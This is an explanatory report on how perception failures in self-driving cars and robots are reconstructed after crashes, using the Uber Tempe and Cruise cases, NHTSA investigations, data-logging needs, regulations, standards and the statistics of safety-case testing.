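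On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo with a modular driving stack, was travelling at about 44 mph (71 km/h) with an operator in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) obtained a playback of the recorded sensor and vehicle data from Uber and used it to build a timeline, which is condensed below.

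| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar, as in all later rows) | Stays still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stays still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between still and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stays still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
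| 1.5 | Other | Stays still, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

Each time the label changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, and with them the evidence that she was moving sideways. It treated an object labelled "other" as stationary and predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane. It could predict that someone would cross outside a crosswalk only if it had continuously labelled them a pedestrian, and it never labelled her as one.

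The software limited braking to 7 m/s² and the rate at which braking could increase to 5 m/s³, so full braking took 1.4 seconds to build up. Under these limits, the calculated stopping distance from 20 metres per second is about 42 metres, so the car would have had to start braking a little over two seconds before impact to stop in time. At that moment the software classified her as a bicycle travelling along the next lane. By the time it placed her in the car's path, braking immediately within the same limits would have lowered the impact speed only from 39 mph to about 35 mph.

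The car didn't brake then either. Uber had programmed it to suppress braking for one second in an emergency, because the company worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard. The operator got no alert until 0.2 seconds before impact. She had been looking down for most of the last six seconds, and the NTSB found that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Unstable perception was one of several causes, and investigators could tell them apart because the software had recorded its labels, predictions and plans.

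Video alone would have been misleading. The woman appears in the forward camera's recording only about two seconds before impact, more than three seconds after the radar detected her. NTSB investigators who visited the site at the same time of night found that visibility was considerably better than it appeared in the video. A sensor might have been able to register her even earlier than the radar did, since she was already about three metres into the road when the radar detected her.

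Two simulations tested how other software would have handled the same approach. In Uber's, a version from September 2018 recognised her as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact, braked and avoided the crash. But Uber had made several changes by then, including keeping an object's history when its label changed and allowing for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, so the simulation doesn't show which change made the difference. A better test would keep the old software, fix her label as "bicycle" from the first detection, and rerun prediction and planning. The table gives some reason to think the car would still have hit her, because whenever a label lasted long enough for the software to predict a path, that path ran along the lane.

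Volvo simulated the crash with its emergency braking on, which Uber's system switched off whenever it controlled the car. The simulated car avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed that the sensors worked ideally, so its braking system probably could not have done much better than this.

### San Francisco, 2023: a wrong account of the collision

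In the Cruise crash of 2 October 2023, the main perception error came after the impact. A human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which also hit her. Cruise commissioned a technical review from the engineering firm Exponent. According to IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*, Exponent concluded that the Cruise car had accurately detected, classified and tracked both the pedestrian and the other car before the first collision.

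The Cruise car then classified its impact with her as a side collision. It was programmed to pull over after a side collision and to make an emergency stop after a frontal one. Carrier Management (2024) reports that most of her body, except her legs, was outside the lidar's view by then and that the car failed to locate her. It dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres), according to Luu's notes on the law firm Quinn Emanuel's companion report.

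An investigator who looked only at events up to the impact would have found little wrong with this car's perception. The full recording also mattered to the regulator. Cruise acknowledges that California's motor vehicle department suspended its permits partly because the company had not disclosed the dragging at a meeting the next morning. The public evidence is limited because, as Koopman (2024) notes in his analysis of the crash, the published version of Exponent's report is redacted and outsiders don't have the vehicle data to rerun the collision classifier.

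### Tesla's driver assistance in poor visibility

Since October 2024, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, has been investigating Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) in glare, fog and airborne dust. FSD relies only on cameras. A separate function is supposed to detect when visibility is too poor for the cameras and warn the driver. In March 2026, NHTSA moved the case to an engineering analysis. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. According to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*, the analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles and is a stage that typically precedes a recall.

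In the crashes it reviewed, NHTSA found that FSD did not detect the poor visibility or did not warn the driver until immediately before impact. In the further crashes disclosed in Tesla's responses, FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. These findings concern individual crashes, and a safety defect in the warning function is still only alleged. According to Tesla's own analysis, a later update to the function might have affected three of the nine crashes.

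The count of nine may be too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying such crashes uniformly, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting. In a separate inquiry, NHTSA (2025) noted that Tesla had reported many crashes months late. Tesla attributed the delays to a data-collection problem that it says it has fixed.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter sent to Tesla in July, asks for much the same timeline as the procedure above. For each kind of poor visibility, the agency wants four intervals:

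- from the obstruction coming into view to the system recognising it;
- from recognition to the decision to stay engaged or hand over;
- from detection to the driver's alert;
- from the alert to disengagement.

For each crash, the agency also wants logs, video with and without annotations, a recreation of what the driver's screen would have shown, and a rendering of FSD's planned path with the relevant road users. The letter doesn't show whether Tesla's cars recorded what the agency needs.

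### Other cases in 2026

In September, NHTSA opened an investigation of openpilot, driver-assistance software from comma.ai that owners install themselves. *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* (Lambert, 2026) reports that in all five crashes, the car hit a stopped or slow vehicle in its lane. NHTSA confirmed that the system was on or engaged in several of them. The agency's early view is that openpilot "may not have adequately detected or responded to" those vehicles.

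A Chinese report, 凤凰网's *第三方后装智驾闯大祸* (2026), quotes comma.ai as saying that openpilot limits its own braking by design, so a car could detect a stopped vehicle and still hit it. In at least one fatal crash, the device may also have been running a version of openpilot modified by a third party, in which case tests of the official version might reveal nothing about that crash.

Waymo's cars have repeatedly passed school buses that were stopped with their lights flashing. The company recalled its software in December 2025, and in November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked, citing a large number of reported incidents. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that most of them happened after Waymo said it had fully deployed the fix. A car may pass a bus because it fails to detect the lights, or because it detects them and plans badly, and the number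 of incidents doesn't show which happened. The same is true of the 58 incidents that led NHTSA to open an investigation in October 2025 into Teslas running red lights or driving on the wrong side of the road with FSD engaged.

The agency has been more direct about emergency scenes. In a July letter to the industry, its head wrote that driverless cars had failed to recognise and respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026) reports that the letter named no companies or incidents, so outsiders can't check the claim case by case. (The next section covers the new safety requirements the government is developing.) The article also mentions an open investigation of a Waymo car that struck a nine-year-old girl in January as she ran out from behind a double-parked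 SUV. That case depends largely on when any part of her first came into a sensor's view.

The developer Avride recalled 223 vehicles in August because its software could change lanes or merge without yielding. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system* says the investigation behind the recall had also cited cars that failed to slow for stopped vehicles, which the recall's description doesn't mention. Less has been established about whether Tesla robotaxis speed in school zones. That claim, in NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), comes from a petition with three video links, and the agency has so far only agreed to evaluate it.

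A crash report that says driver assistance was engaged establishes very little about what the car perceived. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes federal records so redacted that the public cannot tell what happened. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) covers two crashes in which Teslas stood still in live lanes with driver assistance engaged, and Tesla redacted the reasons. In another fatal crash, at a house in Texas, the NTSB found that the driver had overridden Autopilot by fully pressing the accelerator (Law360, *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*). Without the pedal data, it might have looked as if Autopilot had failed to detect the house.

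### What the recorders store

Most new cars have an event data recorder, which saves data such as speed, braking, accelerator position and seat-belt use around the time of a crash. US rules long required only five seconds of data before impact. A rule issued in December 2024 extends this to 20 seconds. In the Tempe crash, a five-second record would have begun after the radar first detected the pedestrian. The Volvo's own modules covered 8 to 15 seconds. Investigators used them to confirm the speeds in Uber's data, but the modules held no data about the pedestrian.

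Some countries also require a recorder for automated driving. Under the United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping, the recorder logs when the system switched on or off, asked the driver to take over, or began an emergency manoeuvre. The data show whether the driver or the system was in control, but don't include a list of detected objects.

Any further evidence depends on the manufacturer. NHTSA's *Summary Report Standing General Order ADAS L2* warns that data recording and transmission may vary widely between companies, so crash counts are a poor basis for comparing them. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* cites an NTSB finding that Ford's data links were not designed to send crash data. Ford learned of one fatal crash two weeks after it happened, from social media.

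For an end-to-end model that keeps no object list, the two right-hand columns of the Tempe table would be blank. The investigator would know that the car slowed only gently before impact, but not whether the network had failed to detect the woman, predicted she would stay in the next lane, or detected her correctly and planned badly. A driver's display of surrounding vehicles helps only partly, because the planned path may not depend on what the display shows.

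### Filling the gap by rerunning the model

Replay can recover much of what the car didn't store. The investigator feeds the recorded frames to the same version of the model and compares the paths it plans with the recorded ones. If they differ by more than the noise floor, the replay hasn't reproduced the crash. Many driving models carry information over from earlier frames, so the replay must either start early enough to rebuild that information or load a saved copy of it.

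Once the replay matches, the investigator can remove the pedestrian or the vehicle ahead from the frames and compare the planned paths, using the same controls as in any other object-removal test. Glare is harder to remove because editing cannot recover detail where sunlight has saturated the camera, and any vehicle an image generator added there would be made up. It is safer to start with clear recordings of similar approaches, add glare in steps, and note the level at which the model stops braking.

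Internal activations could partly replace the missing object list. A probe trained on other drives could estimate the distance to the vehicle ahead from the activations in each replayed frame. The investigator would first have to test the probe in glare, because one that works in clear weather may fail in glare even though the network still holds the information. An accurate estimate would not show whether the model used the distance, but the investigator could test that by activation patching. The reliability of these methods in crash investigations is unknown, because the experiments described in earlier sections used research models on recorded or simulated scenes. A written reason in the log cannot replace these methods unless it has passed the editing tests described earlier.

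### What the vehicle would have to log

Reconstruction depends on saving the model's inputs. For example, a car with eight 1.2-megapixel cameras, each recording 30 frames per second at 1.5 bytes per pixel, would produce about 13 gigabytes of uncompressed images in 30 seconds. Storing every activation of a 32-layer model with 2,000 tokens of 2,048 numbers each, at two bytes per number and ten plans per second, would take about 79 gigabytes for the same period. These figures are only illustrative, but saving the inputs and recomputing the activations usually takes less storage.

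| What to save | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Camera frames as the network received them, with capture times | Replay; finding when the hazard came into view |
| Software version, weights, settings and sensor calibration | Rerunning the model that was actually in the car |
| Information carried over between frames, and any random noise | Reproducing the same plan |
| Planned paths and the commands sent to the vehicle | Checking the replay; finding changes made after planning |
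| Detected objects, if any, monitor scores and alerts | Finding when the system first represented the hazard |
| Driver inputs and the active driving mode | Separating the driver's actions from the software's |

Ordinary crash triggers would miss some of this. The Cruise crash shows that recording has to continue until the car has finally stopped. If a car stops in a live lane and another vehicle hits it later, the recorder may already have overwritten the frames that explain why it stopped, so an unexplained stop should also trigger a save.

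## What laws and standards require, and how audit results enter a safety case

Few laws require developers to keep everything needed to reconstruct a crash. Even fewer require them to show, before a machine goes into service, that the machine's actions depend on what its sensors registered. Most regulators require performance evidence (results from tests and operation), records, and an account of how the company manages safety. The table shows the requirements as of December 2026.

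| Rule | Status | Kind of evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| UN Global Technical Regulation 26 | Adopted; takes effect through national law | Safety case, tests, monitoring in service |
| UN Regulation 185 | Awaiting entry into force, possible from 30 January 2027 | The same |
| EU type approval for driverless vehicles | In force | Documented safety, tests |
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Adopted; apply from December 2027 or August 2028 | Performance, records, some transparency |
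| EU Machinery Regulation | In force; most duties apply from 20 January 2027 | Risk assessment, records, a limited form of explanation |
| US performance standard for automated driving | In preparation | Objective tests |
| US crash-reporting order | In force | Records |
| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act | Law since 2024; largely not yet implemented | Safe and legal driving, records |
| China's GB 44721-2026 | Published; applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 | Mainly performance evidence |

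### UN rules for automated driving

On 24 June 2026, governments adopted two UN rules for self-driving vehicles under different treaties, with closely matching technical requirements. One is a global regulation, which the United States and China both voted for. Under its treaty, each member country is expected to start a process for putting all or part of the text into national law. A country that finds it cannot do so gives written notice, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

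Regulation 185 uses type approval, in which an authority approves a vehicle model before sale and other member countries recognise the approval. The United Nations (2026) notified members of the text on 30 July. The text counts as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of members object.

Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary of the draft global regulation, describes a duty to detect and respond to objects, with no numerical limits or prescribed technology. The older UN regulation on automated lane keeping was more specific. Its original version, which covered speeds up to 60 km/h, required the manufacturer to declare how far ahead the sensors could detect other road users. The declared distance had to be at least 46 metres, and a test had to confirm it.

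The new rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring in service than on pass/fail tests, as Japan's representative told the UN vehicle forum in March (session report on GlobalAutoRegs). A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* describes its parts as claims, arguments and evidence. According to UN News (2026), authorities audit the safety management system, and the manufacturer's test tools, including simulators, must meet credibility criteria.

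For a perception audit, the most useful provisions concern coverage, meaning how completely the tests represent the conditions the vehicle will meet. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes them by paragraph. The manufacturer must state its metrics and targets and explain how it selected scenarios "to provide reasonable coverage of the ODD and its boundaries" (the ODD, or operational design domain, is the stated conditions in which the system is meant to work). Assessors judge the combined coverage of simulation, track and road tests. Foretellix, which sells software for measuring coverage, also claims that miles driven are not evidence. That goes further than the paragraphs it quotes, which include road tests in the assessment.

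None of these paragraphs requires a manufacturer to show what inside the network produced an action. In October, Japan proposed that the UN group discuss possible requirements specific to end-to-end driving. Its paper, summarised on GlobalAutoRegs, lists limited visibility into decisions, poor reproducibility and difficulty in finding the cause of accidents. At the same meeting, Britain pointed out that Regulation 185 has no provisions for assessing some of its requirements. An auditor may therefore have no specified way to check whether a manufacturer has met them.

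### The EU's AI Act and its machinery law

The AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, to be suitably accurate and robust, and to withstand inputs designed to mislead them, which would include adversarial patches. They must be transparent enough for the organisation using them to interpret the output. The instructions for use must describe the system's ability to explain its output, but only "where applicable", so the act doesn't guarantee an explanation for each action.

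An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus has postponed these rules, most of which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into certain regulated products.

The act's high-risk rules do not apply directly to cars. The act lists vehicle law in Section B of its Annex I, so the European Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules. Until it does, driverless vehicles need approval under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which requires the manufacturer to document the absence of unreasonable risk.

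Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that the Omnibus also moved machinery to Section B. According to Linklaters' *Omnibus agreement*, negotiators considered exempting medical devices and toys in the same way but did not. A surgical robot could therefore face the high-risk rules in 2028, while a warehouse robot running the same network would not.

The warehouse robot comes under the Machinery Regulation, whose text contains three relevant duties for machines with "self-evolving behaviour" and some autonomy:

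- The control system must not let the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space.
- Where software performs a safety function, the machine must record data on its safety-related decisions, and the data must remain available for a year.
- Where relevant, the machine must communicate its planned actions to operators, including "what it is going to do and why".

The last duty comes closest to a legal requirement for explanation, but it appears among the rules on ergonomics and is meant to help people work beside the machine. A robot that announces "picking up the cup because you asked for it" while reaching for where the cup used to be might still satisfy this duty, because the text includes no test of whether the stated reason produced the movement.

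It is also unclear whether these duties cover a typical VLA. The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", and a developer could argue that a network whose weights stay fixed after training no longer evolves. The same uncertainty applies to the requirement that an outside body assess machine-learning systems that perform safety functions.

### The United States, Britain and China

US manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA can test them afterwards and order recalls. In March 2026, the agency began work on performance requirements for automated driving. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) notes that any resulting standard must be practicable and stated in objective terms. Its test procedures must also let manufacturers check that their vehicles comply.

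NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, said in Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) that the agency wants to identify "behavioral competencies" and tests to measure them. He aims to finish before the president's term ends. The agency scheduled its first request for comments for October 2026, so any binding test of perception is probably years away. NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases, testing and data recording.

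The US already has crash reporting, under an order that NHTSA streamlined in June 2025. From then through the end of that year, companies reported 517 alleged crashes with automated driving systems and 787 with driver assistance. Through July 2026, the agency's follow-up under the revised order contributed to seven investigations and prompted seven recalls. These reports can direct an investigator to a possible perception failure, but the order doesn't require the model inputs needed to confirm one.

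Britain's act requires a vehicle to be able to drive itself safely and legally, and the government must write safety principles that aim for at least the safety of "careful and competent human drivers". The company responsible for an authorised vehicle commits an offence if it gives false safety information or withholds safety information it has a duty to supply. That could matter to an auditor who suspects that a developer has left out unfavourable tests. The act also creates inspectors who investigate incidents to learn from them, not to assign blame. The government planned permits for commercial pilots from spring 2026 and full implementation in the second half of 2027.

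China's mandatory standard covers vehicles that drive themselves under limited conditions, with or without a person ready to take over. It applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later, according to GlobalAutoRegs. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) reports that China's representative told the UN working party that the standard builds on the UN draft and adds more detailed provisions. A separate Chinese standard on data recorders already applies.

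### Standards for cars, robots and aircraft

Standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding, but they say more than the laws do about how to produce evidence.

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as when low sun blinds a camera or a network mistakes a trailer for sky. The standard calls the weakness a functional insufficiency and the circumstance that exposes it a triggering condition. Developers have to look for triggering conditions, test the ones they know, and show that the remaining risk from unknown ones is acceptable. The standard is for road vehicles, but its terms also fit the example of the moved cup, where the shortcut is the functional insufficiency and moving the cup is the triggering condition. If developers never test with the cup moved, the hazard remains unknown.

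ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) applies this thinking to AI in road vehicles. It covers choosing data, deriving safety requirements for the AI component, testing, safety analysis and monitoring in operation. It also has a clause on assurance arguments, the part of a safety case that concerns the AI. It is a publicly available specification, which has a lower status than a full ISO standard.

UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, is about the safety case itself. Developers work through long lists of topics and common mistakes, and either address each required item in the argument or justify leaving it out. An independent assessor then checks the result. The standard doesn't prescribe tests or set a pass mark. It covers autonomous products in general, so robot developers can use it too.

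The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, relies on protective functions such as emergency stops, speed limits and scanners that halt the arm when a person comes near. Engineers can build these functions separately from the learned policy and show how reliably they work. A robot can therefore have excellent protective functions even if its policy often picks up the wrong object. Relying on them works where stopping is safe and people stay at a known distance, but it gives less protection when the danger is the object the robot grasps, such as a knife.

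Humanoids pose a further difficulty because one that loses power may fall on somebody. An ISO group is developing ISO 25785-1, a standard for industrial mobile robots that have to balance actively. It mainly covers stability, so it is unlikely to address whether the robot reached for the right object.

Aviation guidance is more specific about explanation than any of these. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 concept paper on machine learning distinguishes explanations for engineers and investigators from explanations for pilots and controllers during operation. Applicants have to identify who needs an explanation and what for, then choose a method that meets the need. Explanations during operation should also be relevant, timely and valid. The paper covers only systems that assist people or work with them under their authority, and it is guidance, not law. Robot developers could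 still start by identifying who needs an explanation and what for, because a kitchen worker needs a different explanation of a grasp than someone tracing a fault through the action expert.

### One branch of a safety case

A developer's safety case for putting the kitchen arm into service has to cover burns, collisions, power failure and much else. One branch concerns the moved cup, because an arm that reaches for where the cup used to be may grab a hot pan or someone's hand.

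The claim has to be narrow enough to test. "The robot sees objects correctly" is too vague, but an auditor could test "For the 12 listed objects, anywhere on this counter and in normal kitchen lighting, version 4.2 of the policy acts on the object's current position." The auditor counts a failure whenever the gripper first closes more than 3 centimetres from the named object.

Next, the developer must set the acceptance threshold before testing begins. In this example, the wrong-place rate must be below 1.5% per reach, with 95% confidence, in each of three distance bands: less than 10 centimetres from the object's position in training, 10 to 30 centimetres, and more than 30 centimetres. Each band has to pass separately because an overall average could hide a failure at long range, where π0.5 missed most moved targets.

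The main evidence is 200 real rollouts in each band, with new positions drawn at random. A rebuttal is a reason the claim might be false even though this evidence looks good. Writing rebuttals down forces the developer to answer them.

| Rebuttal | Evidence that answers it |
|---|---|
| The new position was one the arm would have visited anyway | A different object in the old place, and test positions away from all places used in training |
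| The arm follows whichever object has moved | The same scenes with a different object named |
| The auditor tested a different model from the one in service | Matching weights, numerical precision, camera calibration and number of actions per observation |
| Success depends on a cue that the test scenes share | Edited images and blocked routes, showing that the object's position drives the movement |
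| A later update brings the shortcut back | A rule that the result expires when the weights change |

In this branch, tests of the network's internals address the fourth rebuttal. They help to show whether the result should hold in a kitchen that looks different, though they can't lower the measured failure rate. They can also supply a new rebuttal. If blocking the direct route from instruction to action made the arm more accurate, the developer would have to explain why that route did no harm in the main test.

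If the far band fails, the developer can retrain the policy or narrow the claim, for instance to objects in a marked area of the counter. Narrowing the claim requires a way to enforce it, such as a separate detector that blocks the task when the cup is outside that area. That detector needs its own branch of the safety case.

The 1.5% figure supports a safety case only if the case also shows how wrong reaches could lead to harm. At 500 reaches a day, it would permit 7.5 wrong reaches a day. That may be tolerable if the gripper is soft and nothing on the counter is hot or sharp. Otherwise the safety case needs a much lower rate or a protective function that makes a wrong reach harmless.

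### What 200 trials without a failure can show

If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which such a run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For n = 200 this gives 1.49%. A good approximation is 3/n, which engineers call the rule of three. The last column of the table shows how often a policy with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 reaches would complete the test without a failure.

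| Trials, all successful | Highest failure rate still plausible | Chance that the good policy passes |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 95% |
| 200 | 1.5% | 82% |
| 600 | 0.5% | 55% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% |

A demanding test thus rejects many policies that meet the target. The usual remedy is to allow some failures in a larger number of trials. One failure in 200 trials raises the upper limit to 2.35%, but one in 315 keeps it just below 1.5%. The auditor has to set the number of trials and allowed failures in advance, because adding trials after a failure until the policy passes makes the confidence level meaningless. Retesting has a similar effect. A policy with a true failure rate of 1.5% passes the 200-trial test about 5% of the time, but a developer who submits three such policies has a 14% chance that at least one will pass. The safety case should therefore report every attempt.

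Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. Suppose the 200 trials come from ten counter layouts with 20 repeats each. If the layout alone decided success, the auditor would really have ten results, and the upper limit would be 26%. Survey statisticians handle partial dependence with an effective sample size,

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)r),

where m is the number of repeats per layout and r is the correlation between them. With r = 0.2, the 200 trials are worth about 42, and the limit is roughly 7%. A run without failures provides no estimate of r, so the safer course is to use a new layout for every trial. LIBERO's starting arrangements, which hardly move the target in some tasks, are far from independent tests of whether a policy can follow it.

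For cars, showing a low failure rate through driving alone soon becomes impractical. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that its fatality rate was no higher than that of US drivers. Waymo's fleet has driven more than 200 million miles, but with many software versions, and a rare shortcut may exist in only one. Developers therefore also test for milder events, such as late braking.

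A European Commission paper summarised on GlobalAutoRegs tested two such indicators, distance to the vehicle ahead and time to collision, on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance separated crashes from normal driving with an AUROC of 0.883, and time to collision did so with an AUROC of 0.832. Both can warn that a car is driving too close to the vehicle ahead, but neither shows whether perception is the reason.

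### Who carries out the audit

A developer can choose easy test positions without meaning to, so it matters who designs the test. Under type approval, a public authority or a test organisation it appoints checks the manufacturer's evidence. These bodies may lack the expertise, because they "lack a frame of reference" for auditing how manufacturers develop AI, according to a UN proposal recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *AI*. A UN group is due to submit guidance in June 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Artificial Intelligence*.

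In December 2024, the US regulator NHTSA proposed AV STEP, a voluntary programme that would have offered companies possible exemptions from vehicle standards in return for reporting, public disclosure and independent assessment. NHTSA withdrew the proposal in June 2026. Crowell's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that the agency expected few companies to take part and that stakeholders had raised concerns about the assessors. Industry groups objected to the reporting burden, while the National Safety Council wanted the programme to be mandatory.

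Britain has raised the possibility of approving a supplier's driving system as a separate unit, which different manufacturers could then install without repeated assessments. According to the British paper, companies may withhold information and legal responsibility may be unclear. Separate approval could also weaken the perception evidence, because a camera mounted 20 centimetres higher captures a different image, and viewpoint changes are among the changes that lower robot policies' scores most.

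A contract can give the auditor some independence where the law doesn't. The developer should freeze the model before the auditor draws the test positions, and the auditor should keep some of them secret for testing later versions. Payment shouldn't depend on the result. The auditor also needs the right to report failed and abandoned runs, since a safety case based only on runs the developer selected would overstate what the policy can do.

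### Whether regulators should require interpretability

Regulators could require a developer to show how a system's inputs led to its actions, or they could judge the system by test results alone. ITF's *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025), from an intergovernmental body with 69 member countries, favours requiring this explanation. It recommends designing vehicle AI to explain how specific inputs lead to specific decisions, so that known risks don't return. It also recommends randomised test scenarios, because manufacturers may otherwise tune their systems to a fixed set.

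In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin went further, arguing that explanations added to an opaque model often misrepresent how it works, and that for certain high-stakes decisions nobody should deploy such a model if an interpretable one performs equally well. For robots, her argument would favour designs such as RageVLA, whose object list an auditor can read and alter. The main dispute is whether an equally good interpretable model exists for city driving, and companies have a commercial interest in the answer.

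Other participants prefer to regulate through tests or company procedures. NHTSA's position follows partly from US law, which requires a standard to be objective. A manufacturer would have no way to know whether it had complied with a rule such as "the model must be interpretable". The Netherlands has proposed that car makers run an AI management system covering data, development, testing and changes. One advantage, according to its paper, is that this would avoid AI-specific product tests and new approval after each model update. The industry associations OICA and CLEPA praise the UN rules for leaving room for innovation, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). In medicine, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in 2021 that current explanation methods can't justify individual decisions and that thorough validation protects patients better.

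The evidence on robots and driving models supports the critics on one point, that rules should not accept attention maps, stated reasons or sparse autoencoder features as proof. Attention maps can miss objects that matter, stated reasons can differ from what drives the action, and the features change with the random seed. A rule that accepted any of these as proof would reward developers for convincing explanations, even if the explanations were wrong.

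But ordinary test results are also inadequate, because a policy with a shortcut can score 98% on familiar scenes. The Dutch proposal is weak here too, because fine-tuning can bring a shortcut back without lowering the normal score, and a management system would catch this only if it repeated the moved-target test after every update.

Requiring tests of what a system's actions depend on would resolve much of the disagreement. A tester can move the cup, change the named object or remove a pedestrian from recorded frames, then measure whether the action changes. These tests work for any design, and NHTSA could write one in objective terms. The developer wouldn't have to hand over its weights for testing, though investigators would need access to them, or to a replay service, after a crash.

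Methods that inspect the network's internals aren't ready to serve as pass/fail tests. A regulator would first need to know how often they miss a shortcut. Researchers can measure that by planting shortcuts in models and checking whether auditors who don't know about them find them. *CADET*'s trial with planted shortcuts was a start, but its developers ran it themselves, and the method did worse when the planner relied only weakly on the shortcuts.
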